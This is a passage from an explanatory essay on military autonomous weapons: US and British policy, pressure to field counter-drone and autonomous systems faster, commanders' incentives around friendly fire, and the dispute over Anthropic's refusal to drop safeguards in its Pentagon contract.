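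Britain, which lost the Tornado to Patriot, published a policy on military AI in 2022 that sounds stricter than the American directive but may be similar in practice. The policy opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and the government said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. The American directive rules out no such category. But the British policy accepts that people can exercise control by setting limits on a weapon's operation beforehand. Either policy might therefore permit a weapon like Harpy, which nobody can stop after launch, if its operators had chosen the search area carefully.

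### Pressure to field weapons sooner

Other American policies from 2026 are meant to get weapons to troops faster. Under Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons, officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov. If they don't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while they complete the paperwork. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

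There is a good case for some of this. Before the fatal attack on Tower 22, Army Central had refused the base's request for a weapon that could destroy drones. Nobody can know whether a rule like Hegseth's would have reversed that decision, but the rule would have required someone to explain the refusal.

The rule on safety reviews carries more risk for friendly forces. A service may not repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement. An automatic gun might pass its review at a base that flies no drones, then move to one that launches 200 a day. The gun would be the same, but it would have 200 chances a day to hit a friendly drone. To repeat the review,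 reviewers would need to treat the increase in friendly drones as a material change. However, according to the announcement, the memorandum authorises no compromises to the safety of service members.

Hegseth also ordered a much larger change at the end of September, when he created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army then ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and missiles, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. By December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for the command, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal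 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The project's leaders say that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, and they promise not to declare systems "ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Trials with real units should reveal problems that a laboratory misses, but they are a weak test for rare errors. A drone that attacks no friendly forces in 50 trials could still have an error rate of up to 6 percent, by the rule of three. A competition would not provide even that evidence unless its organisers placed friendly vehicles among the targets and penalised drones for hitting them.

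An audit reported by KJZZ found that the office meant to help project teams use AI responsibly had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on six of the ten projects in the audit had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said that their projects' requirements did not follow the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The failure to follow the principles is more worrying than the identified risks, because a careful team should identify risks.

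### Will armed forces restrain themselves?

An unreliable weapon endangers the force that uses it, which gives commanders a selfish reason to be careful. If that reason is strong enough, armed forces will reject dangerous autonomous weapons without any treaty or outside pressure.

Several decisions support this argument, and none of them required an international agreement. The Air Force restricted Patriot while the war was still going on. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it had told crews not to use the automatic mode. In Ukraine, DevDroid has left automatic firing out of its machine guns for fear of hitting Ukrainian soldiers.

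Restraint can also come late. Despite the near misses of 1991, the Air Force intervened only after three airmen had died. A fault shared by hundreds of weapons might cause a disaster without any warning.

Self-interest also leads armed forces to accept some friendly fire. In the First World War, infantry often advanced close behind a moving curtain of their own artillery fire. Shells that fell short killed some of them, but commanders accepted these losses because enemy machine gunners would have killed more if the infantry had arrived after the shelling moved on.

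Jamming can create the same choice with drones. Suppose a force has 1,000 drones, and each enemy vehicle they destroy saves an average of 0.1 friendly soldiers. Without jamming, piloted drones destroy 200 vehicles and save 20 soldiers. With jamming, most lose contact, and the rest destroy 20 vehicles and save two soldiers. Self-targeting drones destroy 200 vehicles with or without jamming, but they kill ten friendly soldiers by mistake, for a net saving of ten. A commander who cares only about his own soldiers should use piloted drones when their links work and self-targeting ones when they don't. The numbers are invented, but they show why a commander who wants to protect his troops may knowingly choose a weapon that will kill some of them.

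Low prices weaken the incentive to add safeguards. If each self-targeting drone costs $500 and a device that halves its rate of friendly fire adds $250, the budget for 1,000 drones buys only 667. Those drones destroy 133 vehicles, which saves about 13 soldiers, and they kill about three by mistake. The net saving is still ten soldiers, so the device provides no overall benefit. It would be worth buying if it prevented nearly all friendly fire, or if the force could not use all 1,000 drones.

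Rivalry adds to the pressure because it makes being slow more dangerous. The White House memorandum claims that America's competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News described predicts a move, partly because of adversaries' progress, towards systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. Planners may respond to a rival's weapon even if it doesn't work reliably or doesn't exist. If both sides then stop requiring human approval, each may suffer more friendly fire without gaining an advantage over the other.

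The argument for self-restraint also assumes that leaders want to keep their soldiers alive. A leader who regards them as expendable will choose whichever drones destroy the most vehicles and see no reason to pay for the safeguard. Russia's willingness to accept very heavy casualties in Ukraine suggests this concern is realistic, although even such a leader may worry about losing scarce pilots and equipment. Democratic leaders may instead be too cautious, because friendly fire can cause more public anger than an equal number of deaths from enemy action. They could keep a weapon under manual control even when automatic mode would save more people.

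Self-restraint is therefore most plausible where mistakes do a force serious harm and are easy to notice, as when an air defence battery shoots down a friendly fighter. It is much less plausible for cheap drones on a front where radio signals are jammed and survivors may blame the enemy for an attack by their own side. It also does little to protect civilians, because a force can keep its own troops safe by using the weapon where none of them are present.

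### A supplier's refusal

Companies that supply the technology can also try to restrict its use. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful use". Anthropic, an American AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

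Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because of the danger to American troops. In a public statement in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them, and that supplying the models for this purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons permanently and said they might prove critical for national defence.

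The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions, and that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise missions and put troops at risk. Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting soldiers, but Amodei's argument was about what the models could safely do, while Parnell's was mainly about who should decide.

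The developer and the commander each have information the other needs to decide whether to deploy a weapon. A developer may know how often its model makes mistakes and in what circumstances, but it does not know how many friendly vehicles will be on a particular road or how many soldiers will die if the weapon holds fire. A commander may know both but lack a reliable error rate for the model. A blanket refusal by the supplier prevents some uses that would save lives, while an unrestricted contract lets a commander use the model without knowing how often it fails. The Pentagon could reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to disclose test results for each proposed use and having its own testers check them.

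The White House memorandum in June settled the question of authority in the government's favour, at least as policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that switched off such a system during battle would endanger troops. But the rule could also delay a supplier's urgent fix for a dangerous fault, unless the government can approve such changes quickly.

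By the beginning of October, C4ISRNET had reported that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.
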